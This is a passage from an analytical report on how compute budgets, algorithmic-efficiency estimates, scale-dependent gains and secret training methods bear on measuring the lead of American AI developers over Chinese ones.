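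By these figures, OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on research and development compute, so comparing only the final runs would understate OpenAI's advantage in resources. Followers that can skip failed experiments should spend a larger share on final runs, which fits MiniMax but not Zhipu AI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without its video models, the share falls to about 12 percent. All these are shares of spending. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the operations actually performed, because chips sit idle more often during research.

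Run size and total effort can move in opposite directions. GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous flagship, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Someone who tracked only run size would have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down.

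Developers used to spend about 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training, or $200 million and $2 million in Epoch AI's illustration. New reinforcement learning methods in late 2024 made post-training so productive that, with the same $2 million of post-training, about $20 million of pre-training was enough for equal performance. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training data and time, and it faced pressure from competitors, so it scaled up post-training on a smaller model instead.

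This also affects the growth factor in the formula for the lead. Epoch AI notes that the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, yet most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which implies growth of at most about 1.6-fold a year. With efficiency tripling every year, a sixteenfold ratio means a lead of about 12 months if the analyst uses the growth rate for the largest runs and about 22 months with the rate for the best models. The second figure is too long if the efficiency estimate leaves out gains from post-training, since those gains allowed the runs to stay small.

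Post-training's share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic has since risen from 5 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in late 2026, according to SemiAnalysis estimates that Qian cites. Pre-training's share fell, but if the two companies' total compute grew as fast as the world's, at 3.3-fold a year, pre-training compute still grew about 2.5-fold over that period, while post-training compute grew more than 250-fold.

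Both counting methods work poorly for reinforcement learning. Counting operations requires knowing how many attempts the model made and how long they were. Counting from hardware requires knowing the utilization, which is low because the model spends much of the time generating text. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. The boundary of a run is also unclear. DeepSeek gave V3 some of its reasoning ability by training it on outputs from an R1-series model, and V3's total excludes that model's compute.

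By October 2026 there was no known public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released that year. Budgets are easier to find. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows $8.95 billion spent on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal use. If 10 to 23 percent of that $5.93 billion paid for final runs, as at the three companies above, an H100 cost $1.50 to $3 an hour, and utilization was 30 to 50 percent, then the final runs of those six months used between 2 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total. There is no way to divide this total among models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* appears to assume about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the pre-training of a single 2026 model, which is within that range but also a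 rough guess. The top of the range is about eight times the bottom. At fifteenfold yearly growth, that difference equals about nine months of growth, more than the whole lead that Sullivan described.

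## How fast algorithms improve, and why the measurements disagree

The growth factor in the formula for the lead combines the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. The examples so far have assumed that efficiency triples every year, but published central estimates range from about 1.7× to about 60× a year. Analysts can count compute roughly, but they have to infer efficiency by comparing how much compute different models needed to perform equally well. Their estimates depend heavily on which models they compare.

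### Training old and new designs to the same score

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI found that image classifiers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet's accuracy in 2019 than in 2012. They rebuilt 15 popular open-source classifiers, changed few of the settings, and recorded how much training each needed to reach that accuracy. The required compute halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7× a year.

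This method measures compute directly, but the result depends on the score models must reach. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point out that an early design can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so newer designs save little. An early design may not reach a hard score even with vastly more compute, and then nearly all the progress looks algorithmic. They calculate that the pace Hernandez and Brown found could vary about tenfold between an easy score and a hard one.

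### Fitting a trend over time

Retraining today's largest models would cost far too much, so later researchers collected published results and fitted formulas to them. Erdil and Besiroglu started from a dataset of 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. In their formula, accuracy depends on data and on a compute term:

compute term = constant + *a* × (year − 2012) + *b* × log(training compute)

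Here *a* measures how much a year of better algorithms helps, and *b* how much extra compute helps. Dividing *a* by *b* converts a year of progress into an equivalent increase in compute. The estimated time for the compute needed to reach a given accuracy to halve is nine months, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 25 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, with an interval from 1.4 to 8.

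Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did the same for text. They used the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and began with a known scaling law:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that remains however large the model and its data become. The researchers added time by letting *N* and *D* grow in effect by a fixed percentage each year. A 2023 model therefore counts as larger and trained on more text than a 2015 model with the same *N* and *D*. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so multiplying the two yearly growth factors gives the yearly growth factor for effective compute.

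"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" uses data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. It estimates that better algorithms alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with an interval from 4.5 to about 14 months. That is 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×), the source of the "3× a year" that many forecasts use. Epoch AI has since recalculated the interval on updated data and got a much wider one, 1.5× to 64× a year.

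Both studies have trouble separating the effect of time from the effect of compute, because compute grew over time. The models of 2023 were both newer and far larger than those of 2015, and the results alone don't show how much each difference contributed to the improvement. If an analyst attributes more of it to size, less is left for algorithms.

The 2024 formula also treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers differ in ways the data don't record and choose their compute partly in response to those differences. If the developers with the best methods also attract the most money, their good results make large budgets look more useful than they are, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If developers with poor methods compensate by using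 more compute, the estimate is too high. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. That would reduce exponential growth from 2.7× a year to about 1.1×.

Differences between developers can be that large. Grok 3 took an estimated 88 times as much compute as DeepSeek's R1 to reach about the same ECI score, even though R1 came out a month earlier. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a factor of 88 equals about four years of progress.

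### Working back from benchmark scores

In the paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues tried to separate compute from time by looking inside families of models. They assumed that

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is how much capability rises with compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. When a developer trains several sizes of model with the same data and methods, *b* stays the same, so any difference in capability must come from compute. That gives *k*. With *k* known, one can calculate *b* for every other model and see how fast it rises.

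Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is 5× a year using the first Llama models, 4× using Llama 2 and 20× using Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 estimate is higher because capability rose less with compute among those models, which leaves more of the industry's progress to be explained by algorithms. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of this result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their overall range for the industry, 1× to 50×, runs from the bottom of the Llama 2 interval to the top of the Llama 3.1 interval, so it depends on twelve models from one company.

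A simpler approach, which needs no formula for capability, is to pick a score, find the first model that reached it, add each later model that reached it with less compute than any before, and draw a line through them. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did this at several score levels for models from 2023 to 2025. His median result, which Epoch AI lists, was 16× a year, but a weighted average of the same lines gives almost 60×. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

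Trend lines fitted to so few models can be far off. At one score level, the compute requirement fell at a rate of 30,000× a year. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around five times less compute. If that gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million×, in a year. The median is much less sensitive to such outliers than the average, so the median, 16×, is the better summary of Scher's data.

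The table converts these estimates to yearly gains and adds another statistical estimate, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, that Epoch AI lists. Some of the intervals are 95 percent intervals from a single calculation, Scher's is an 80 percent interval for an overall judgement, and those from the 2025 ECI paper show the spread across several calculations.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Interval |
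|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classifiers retrained to AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Published image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models' loss, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3×, or 1.5–64× on updated data |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model, mostly pre-training | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models at each date | 6× | 1–50× |
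| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with the best algorithms at each date | 9× | 3–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Cheapest model to reach each level | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher, 2025 | Cheapest model to reach each level | 16× (median), 60× (weighted average) | 2–200× around a judgement of 20× |

At least one direct comparison fits a rate of several times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this that algorithms improved by 2× to 5× a year.

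### What the figures count

Scher's estimate and the ones that follow the frontier measure different things. Scher measured catch-up efficiency, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. An analyst needs frontier efficiency to work out how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Frontier efficiency is how much more the leader can do with a given amount of compute as its methods improve. Repeating a result is usually easier than achieving it first, because the follower knows that the level is reachable, may have read how others reached it, and can train on the outputs of models that are already there. Using 16× as the leader's own rate will therefore probably make the lead look too short.

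Frontier efficiency is harder to measure because nobody has trained a model with the methods of 2020 and today's compute, which would show how far those methods lag behind the methods of 2026. The fits to the most capable models are used to estimate how such a model would perform. But catch-up figures are not always higher than frontier figures. Hernandez and Brown also measured the compute needed to repeat an old result, and their rate is the lowest in the table.

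Missing data on closed models also distort the estimates. If OpenAI was first to reach some score, using a modest amount of compute that it never disclosed, the first model in the dataset with that score may be a less efficient one, such as Grok 3. The fall in compute from that model to the next then partly reflects how xAI compares with other developers, and would appear even if nobody's methods had improved. None of these estimates fully captures the gains from post-training either, because developers disclose so little about how much compute it uses.

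Much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may also come from better data. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If algorithmic efficiency grew 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. Developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on data.

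Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, makes the gains look larger still. DistilBERT, a language model distilled from BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. This apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Ho and colleagues still got 6× after excluding distilled models from their main estimate, so distillation can't be the whole explanation, although developers often don't disclose it.

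The estimates also depend on the test. The 2024 study used loss on ordinary text, while the 2025 studies used benchmarks, which developers can train for specifically. If models improve faster on benchmarks than at other work, the higher figures overstate the general gain. Epoch AI expects this effect to be small, since models that do better on benchmarks usually do somewhat better at other work too.

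### Gains that grow with scale

All the formulas above assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates how wrong this could be with a deliberately extreme alternative. The usual model sets capability equal to *A* × *T*, where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. The alternative replaces *A* with the smaller of *A* and *T*. With *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* further has no effect until the developer gets more compute.

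Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption by experiment. They first asked which inventions could account for the roughly 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They took a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The savings were small:

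| Newer component | Compute saving in the small model |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD, two procedures for adjusting the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a way to represent the order of words | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05× |

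The savings from separate improvements don't simply multiply. The complete modern Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, while multiplying the separate improvements predicts 21.7 times. Replacing a single part may do extra damage because the other parts no longer suit it. Even with generous allowances from other studies for better data, tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs, the total stayed below 100 times, leaving a factor of at least 290 unexplained.

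They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Increasing compute tenfold cut the reducible loss, the part above the minimum *E*, by about 19 percent for the Transformer and 14 percent for the LSTM. Extending these trends to 2017 levels of compute gives the Transformer an advantage of 77×. In contrast, a Transformer without its post-2017 components improved with scale almost as fast as the modern one.

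The other gain that grew with scale came from dividing compute differently between parameters and data. A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues led developers to make models too large for their training text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at 2023 compute levels, this correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and the switch from LSTMs to Transformers reduced it by a factor of 352. With smaller improvements included, the total gain is 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny training run, the total gain over the same period is only about 20×, or 1.3× a year. By comparison, Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have given 32× in ten years.

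These totals are uncertain because they extrapolate so far. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 estimate is for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than a hundred thousand times as much. If the measured difference in slope between the two designs is off by 25 percent, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. Better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap between the designs. The figures were also different in an earlier version of the paper, for which Epoch AI reported a total gain of over 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP and 2.23× a year. Part of the difference from 3,360× comes from the larger training run, since the gain grows with scale.

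Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found weaker support for the same idea. They trained two sizes of nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, with and without various inventions. The inventions they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. Those they expected to help mainly large models made the smaller nanoGPT worse and only matched the baseline in the larger one. The trend is in the predicted direction, but the experiment doesn't show that these methods ever beat the baseline.

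The two groups also classify some inventions differently. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain from mixture-of-experts designs at about 7× and expect it mainly in very large models, while Gundlach and colleagues use a constant 2×. Sanderson and colleagues also count an efficiency gain at every scale from FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention. Gundlach and colleagues count none because FlashAttention saves time and energy but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

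### One set of methods, two developers

If gains grow with scale, no single multiplier can convert both a leader's compute and a smaller follower's into effective compute. Totals from Gundlach and colleagues can illustrate this. A run that would have taken 10¹⁶ FLOP with 2012 methods needs 20 times less compute with 2023 methods, and one that would have taken 1.3 × 10²² FLOP needs 3,360 times less. This example assumes that the saving rises smoothly between these points, by about 2.3× for each tenfold increase in the compute needed with 2012 methods. It also assumes that the leader has 16 times the follower's compute and that both use all the new methods.

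| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used (FLOP) | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Saving from the new methods | 3,360× | about 690× |
| Compute needed for the same result with the old methods (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |

When both developers used the old methods, the ratio of their effective compute was 16. Once both have adopted the new methods, the ratio is 78, measured in old-method compute, even though the follower has copied everything and neither has bought more chips. An analyst who multiplied both developers' compute by 3,360 would overestimate the follower's effective compute almost fivefold. With the range of slopes that Gundlach and colleagues consider, the new ratio could be from 36 to about 375.

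The new ratio is so large partly because of the unit, and it is 16 again if the analyst measures in new-method compute. But the performance gap does grow. By the measured slopes, a developer with 16 times its rival's compute has a reducible loss 17 percent lower when both train LSTMs and 23 percent lower when both train Transformers.

The choice of baseline can also determine whether efficiency appears to improve over time. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design. Compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, it stays at 2×. Every model in the series uses the same methods, so the apparent yearly gain comes entirely from rising compute.

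This would mean that export controls on chips also limit what a country gains from new algorithms, including published ones. They might even limit which algorithms its developers discover, since a method that works only in large runs can look useless in a small test. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) concludes that attempts to slow algorithmic progress without limiting compute will probably fail. Sanderson and colleagues emphasise, however, that chip restrictions can't stop a country's progress altogether, because some methods help at every scale.

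It is much less clear that scale-dependent gains separate American from Chinese developers today. The best evidence for such gains concerns the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which developers in both countries made years ago. Gundlach and colleagues found almost no such effect in the later components they tested, and their study stops at 2023. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale. But it also cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement learning methods changed how fast performance rose with compute. If that holds for frontier models, developers with more compute would gain more from the same post-training methods, and the efficiency rates in the table would not apply equally to both countries.

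## Secret efficiency gains and how outsiders try to infer them

The yearly rates above describe the industry as a whole, or its best models at each date. A developer's lead over a rival also depends on methods that only one of them has, which developers have commercial reasons to keep secret. Outsiders can see a model's scores, but these depend on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer discloses neither, outsiders can't tell from the scores whether a better result came from a secret algorithm or a larger training run.

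Two invented developers show why this matters.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Efficiency, relative to a reference method | 1 | 5 |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Effective compute if B gets as many chips as A | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Effective compute if A learns B's method | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

Today the two models score the same. If B gets as many chips as A, B moves ahead by a factor of five in effective compute, or about seven months if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. If an engineer takes B's method to A instead, A moves ahead by the same amount. Equal scores today could therefore precede a seven-month lead for either one. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the data aren't enough to determine which of several explanations is true.

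### Efficiency inferred from scores

An analyst may try to fill the gap by inferring efficiency from the scores themselves. She works out how much compute a reference method would have needed to reach the model's score, then divides by her guess at the compute the developer really used. To estimate effective compute, she multiplies that guess by the efficiency she has just found:

effective compute = guessed compute × (compute implied by the score ÷ guessed compute)

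The analyst's guess about training compute cancels out of the estimate of effective compute. For developer B, a guess of 10²⁴ FLOP gives an efficiency of 100 and a guess of 10²⁶ gives 1, but effective compute is 10²⁶ either way. The resulting lead is only the gap in scores expressed in another unit, though it looks as if it came from chips and algorithms. Using it to predict that gap can't fail. To learn anything new, the analyst needs an efficiency figure from somewhere else, such as an earlier model whose compute the developer disclosed.

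Published comparisons sometimes mix compute figures with evidence from benchmark scores. In early 2025 Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, while that of models from elsewhere grew 4.8-fold a year. It lacked compute figures for 11 important models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it inferred them from benchmark scores. Adding them barely changed the growth rates, but because those 11 figures are based on the models' scores, they can't help explain why the models score well.

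### Measuring a developer's own advantage

The problem is easier where compute is known. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They left out reasoning models. For the rest, they fitted a formula that explains each score by the model's training compute, its release period and its developer. Tenfold more compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the odds) by 0.79. If a developer's models score higher than their compute and date predict, the developer gets a positive effect, which converts into a multiplier on compute:

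efficiency factor = 10^(developer effect ÷ 0.79)

By this measure, DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft uses it about 60 times as efficiently. The factor includes everything specific to a company, such as better data or a larger model to learn from, not just algorithms. It also hides variation within the same company, where models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th, after adjusting for date.

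For a lead between countries, the useful comparison is between companies like OpenAI and DeepSeek. The fitted effects imply that OpenAI is about 10 times as efficient as small developers and 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek. When Mertens and colleagues include only major developers, the advantage over DeepSeek falls to 1.9 times. At fifteenfold annual growth, those ratios correspond to leads of seven months and three months. Both estimates are very uncertain, because the standard error on OpenAI's effect is nearly as large as the effect. A rough 95 percent interval for OpenAI's efficiency relative to small developers runs from 0.2 to about 550 times.

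The compute figures for large closed models in this dataset are also guesses, taken from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 2.5 times what 500,000 H100s, roughly OpenAI's whole stock at the start of 2025, could do in three months. Mertens and colleagues find that GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model, but overestimating its compute would produce the same result. If the guess is ten times too high and the fitted formula stays the same, 0.79 of the log-odds they credit to scale should go to efficiency.

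They conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, and that secret methods matter more for the performance of small models. The conclusion holds when they exclude models whose compute was guessed. But the excluded models include the large closed ones that secret methods would be most likely to have helped.

### What developers still publish

Better disclosure would solve much of this, but developers now disclose less. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 covered in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers withheld the training code for 80 and released it as open source for 4. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer give parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. Algorithmic insights also increasingly go unpublished for commercial reasons, according to *AI Governance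 to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found an average of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data and training compute were among the least disclosed topics. The drop overstates the decline in openness because the 2025 edition kept only 9 indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and added companies such as xAI that score very low. Individual cases are firmer evidence. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

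*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies have begun to track their own efficiency by measuring how much compute they need to reach a fixed training loss. An outsider who had these figures over time for two companies could compare how fast their methods improve and, if both used the same test, how efficient they are. But voluntary disclosure would give a skewed picture. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that leading companies might publish such a figure to attract customers and staff, while lagging companies would rather not publish theirs.

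### Reading the clues

Without direct figures, analysts rely on indirect evidence. Speed and price are as weak a guide to efficiency as they are to training compute. If a fast model scores as well as a slow one, its developer may have a better method, or may have trained a smaller model on far more text. The AI Futures Project compared DeepSeek's R1 with Western models from around the same time and judged that the Western ones probably offered more performance for their price. This is some evidence against a Chinese advantage in running models cheaply, but only weak evidence about training efficiency.

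Developers usually publish a model card, a document made up mostly of test results, with each release. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions will score well for its size, which looks like efficiency to an outsider.

Benchmark scores are most informative when the model's training compute is known. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that newer models such as R1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outperform older ones trained with the same compute. It left out many of the top performers, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no compute estimate. Even when outsiders know a model's size, they can't tell from a striking score what caused it. Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with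 nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI credits only careful selection and cleaning of the training data, but Epoch AI notes that the Olmo 3 models were also trained on other models' outputs.

Researchers who change jobs take know-how with them, and some later publish. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can protect specific information but not general expertise. A paper by a former employee can therefore show which approaches the old employer took seriously, but it is unlikely to include how much compute a method saved in a full-size run, the figure an analyst would need.

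Job advertisements show what a company plans to work on, but not whether the work succeeded. Epoch AI has used 1,604 of them to infer the strategies of Chinese labs. Patents are even less useful. China receives more AI patents than the United States, but patenting a method requires publishing it, so a company that wants to keep an algorithm secret won't apply.

Outsiders learn the most from open models, though usually some time after the developer began using a method. DeepSeek has revealed two much-discussed methods. Multi-head latent attention compresses a model's record of earlier text, so the model needs less memory. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Anyone can find the attention design in the model's files, because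 the model can't run without it. But the parameters don't show which training procedure produced them, so outsiders know about GRPO only because DeepSeek described it.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the chip-hours of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and on less powerful chips. Epoch AI credits latent attention, a mixture-of-experts design and lower-precision arithmetic. Because DeepSeek disclosed all this, outsiders can measure its efficiency much more easily than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. If an American company had found an equally good method and used it secretly, DeepSeek would still appear to be ahead in the public record.

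### How long a secret lasts

A secret method matters less if competitors soon rediscover it. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI and first author of the 2024 and 2025 studies of algorithmic progress, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind presented it in late 2020. Within seven months, on the same day that DeepMind published its own paper, a small academic team published a similar system, RoseTTAFold. Until then the team had known the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its specific architecture or training methods. On the proteins from the contest that had made AlphaFold 2 famous, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2, and it used roughly half the training compute.

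The other example is OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Several labs followed with similar models within months. Ho has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the secret lasted longer than the gap between releases.

Both cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a spectacular result, so everyone else learned that it was possible and worth a large effort. A method that merely halves the cost of training produces no such announcement. Competitors may not know there is anything to look for, and if the method stays secret, it never appears in a list of replication times.

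Still, replication times can be converted into a lead. Suppose both sides' compute and efficiency grow at the same steady rates, but the follower's methods are always those the leader had *L* months ago. If efficiency multiplies by *a* each year and effective compute by *g*, then

lead from secrecy, in months = *L* × ln(*a*) ÷ ln(*g*)

If efficiency triples and effective compute grows fifteenfold each year, each month of secrecy adds about 0.4 months to the lead. A seven-month delay like AlphaFold 2's adds just under three months. Ho points out that a follower who learns of a method must also train a new model with it, which might take another three months. The total delay would then be ten months and would add about four months to the lead. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year and compute still grows fivefold, a ten-month delay adds almost six months.

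### Whether secrets will keep leaking

The AI Futures Project expects the efficiency gap between the United States and China to stay small because "algorithmic secrets are leaky". Companies learn about each other's models by using them, reading model cards and papers, and hiring and questioning each other's researchers. The Project cites as evidence that all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. Governments could crack down, but researchers confined to a military base without their phones would quit, and progress would slow. It therefore expects some leakage to continue through 2027 and 2028.

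*Mutually Assured Deregulation* draws a similar conclusion from the movement of researchers. In 2022, 47 percent of top AI researchers had done their undergraduate degrees in China, and many change employers often. But researchers can change employers without changing countries. Ho notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017.

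The companies' similar scores are also weaker evidence of leaks than they seem, because scores reflect both compute and efficiency. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a lag of seven months corresponds to a fivefold ratio. If the top American labs put 16 times as much compute into training, as IFP's ratio would imply, the Chinese labs must be about three times as efficient. Leaks can't explain that advantage, since a follower who copied every method would only match the leader's efficiency. Either the ratio is wrong for training runs, or Chinese labs gain from something else, such as their own methods or training on American models' outputs. The AI Futures Project may still be right about leaks.

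Others expect larger gaps. Security for algorithms has probably received less attention than security for finished models, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, so companies have room to tighten it. By the formula above, a two-year delay would make secrecy alone worth almost ten months. Some gains may not spread even without security. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers on small budgets catch up with the frontier, assumes for simplicity that everyone shares the same algorithmic progress. But it acknowledges that a company can keep gains to itself if they depend on its own data or combination of models, hardware and software. Small developers would still catch up eventually as long as some progress remained shared, but they could take much longer. Mertens and colleagues likewise think that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

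AI itself could widen the gaps if it starts finding many of the improvements. A company would then use its best model to discover methods for improving the next one, and no departing employee would necessarily know them all. The report by Toner and colleagues draws on a July 2025 workshop of researchers from AI companies, government and universities. Participants disagreed about how likely a rapid acceleration is but broadly agreed that it is possible, and Toner and colleagues warn that it could happen in secret, with few visible effects at first. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. Interviewees also named pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, a culture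 of boasting and insiders who leak milestones. But leaked milestones usually don't reveal how a company achieved them.

### Who innovates faster

If secrets did stop leaking, the efficiency gap would depend on how much each side discovers on its own. Ho doubts that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can out-innovate them, because testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of compute and because rich companies can pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. He also notes that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

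One can reasonably argue the opposite, and Ho makes part of that argument himself. A developer short of chips has a strong incentive to find methods that save compute, and it can risk trying unusual ones because each of its runs costs less. A company about to start a very large run will prefer methods it trusts. Latent attention and GRPO both came from DeepSeek, and the newsletter AI Under Heaven credits Chinese labs with leading the world in research on making models more efficient. Ho also grants that some of the famous American inventions may not have needed much compute to discover.

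But scarcity can also push a developer to imitate. AI Under Heaven describes Chinese labs under intense commercial pressure that let an American company risk trying something new, then use their limited chips on whatever worked. Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu AI, has said that Chinese breakthroughs have optimized models rather than developed the underlying principles. If he is right, Chinese labs could be very good at reducing the compute needed for existing abilities and still depend on others for new ones. An efficiency factor estimated from their smaller models would then be weak evidence of whether they could take the lead.

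The historical record supports Ho's view, but it is hard to say how strongly, because his examples come mostly from companies that announced what they had done. American companies now publish less, while DeepSeek still describes its methods, so a count of recent published inventions would overstate China's contribution.

A larger supply of researchers might make up for some of the missing compute. The AI Futures Project considers a case in which China has two to four times as much talent as the United States and concludes that this advantage would hardly matter. In its model of AI research, a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers, all as good as the best humans, speeds up progress only 25-fold because they run short of compute for experiments. That figure is a forecast rather than a measurement. If returns diminished at the same rate throughout, two to four times as many researchers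 would make progress 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, which is a larger effect than the Project suggests.

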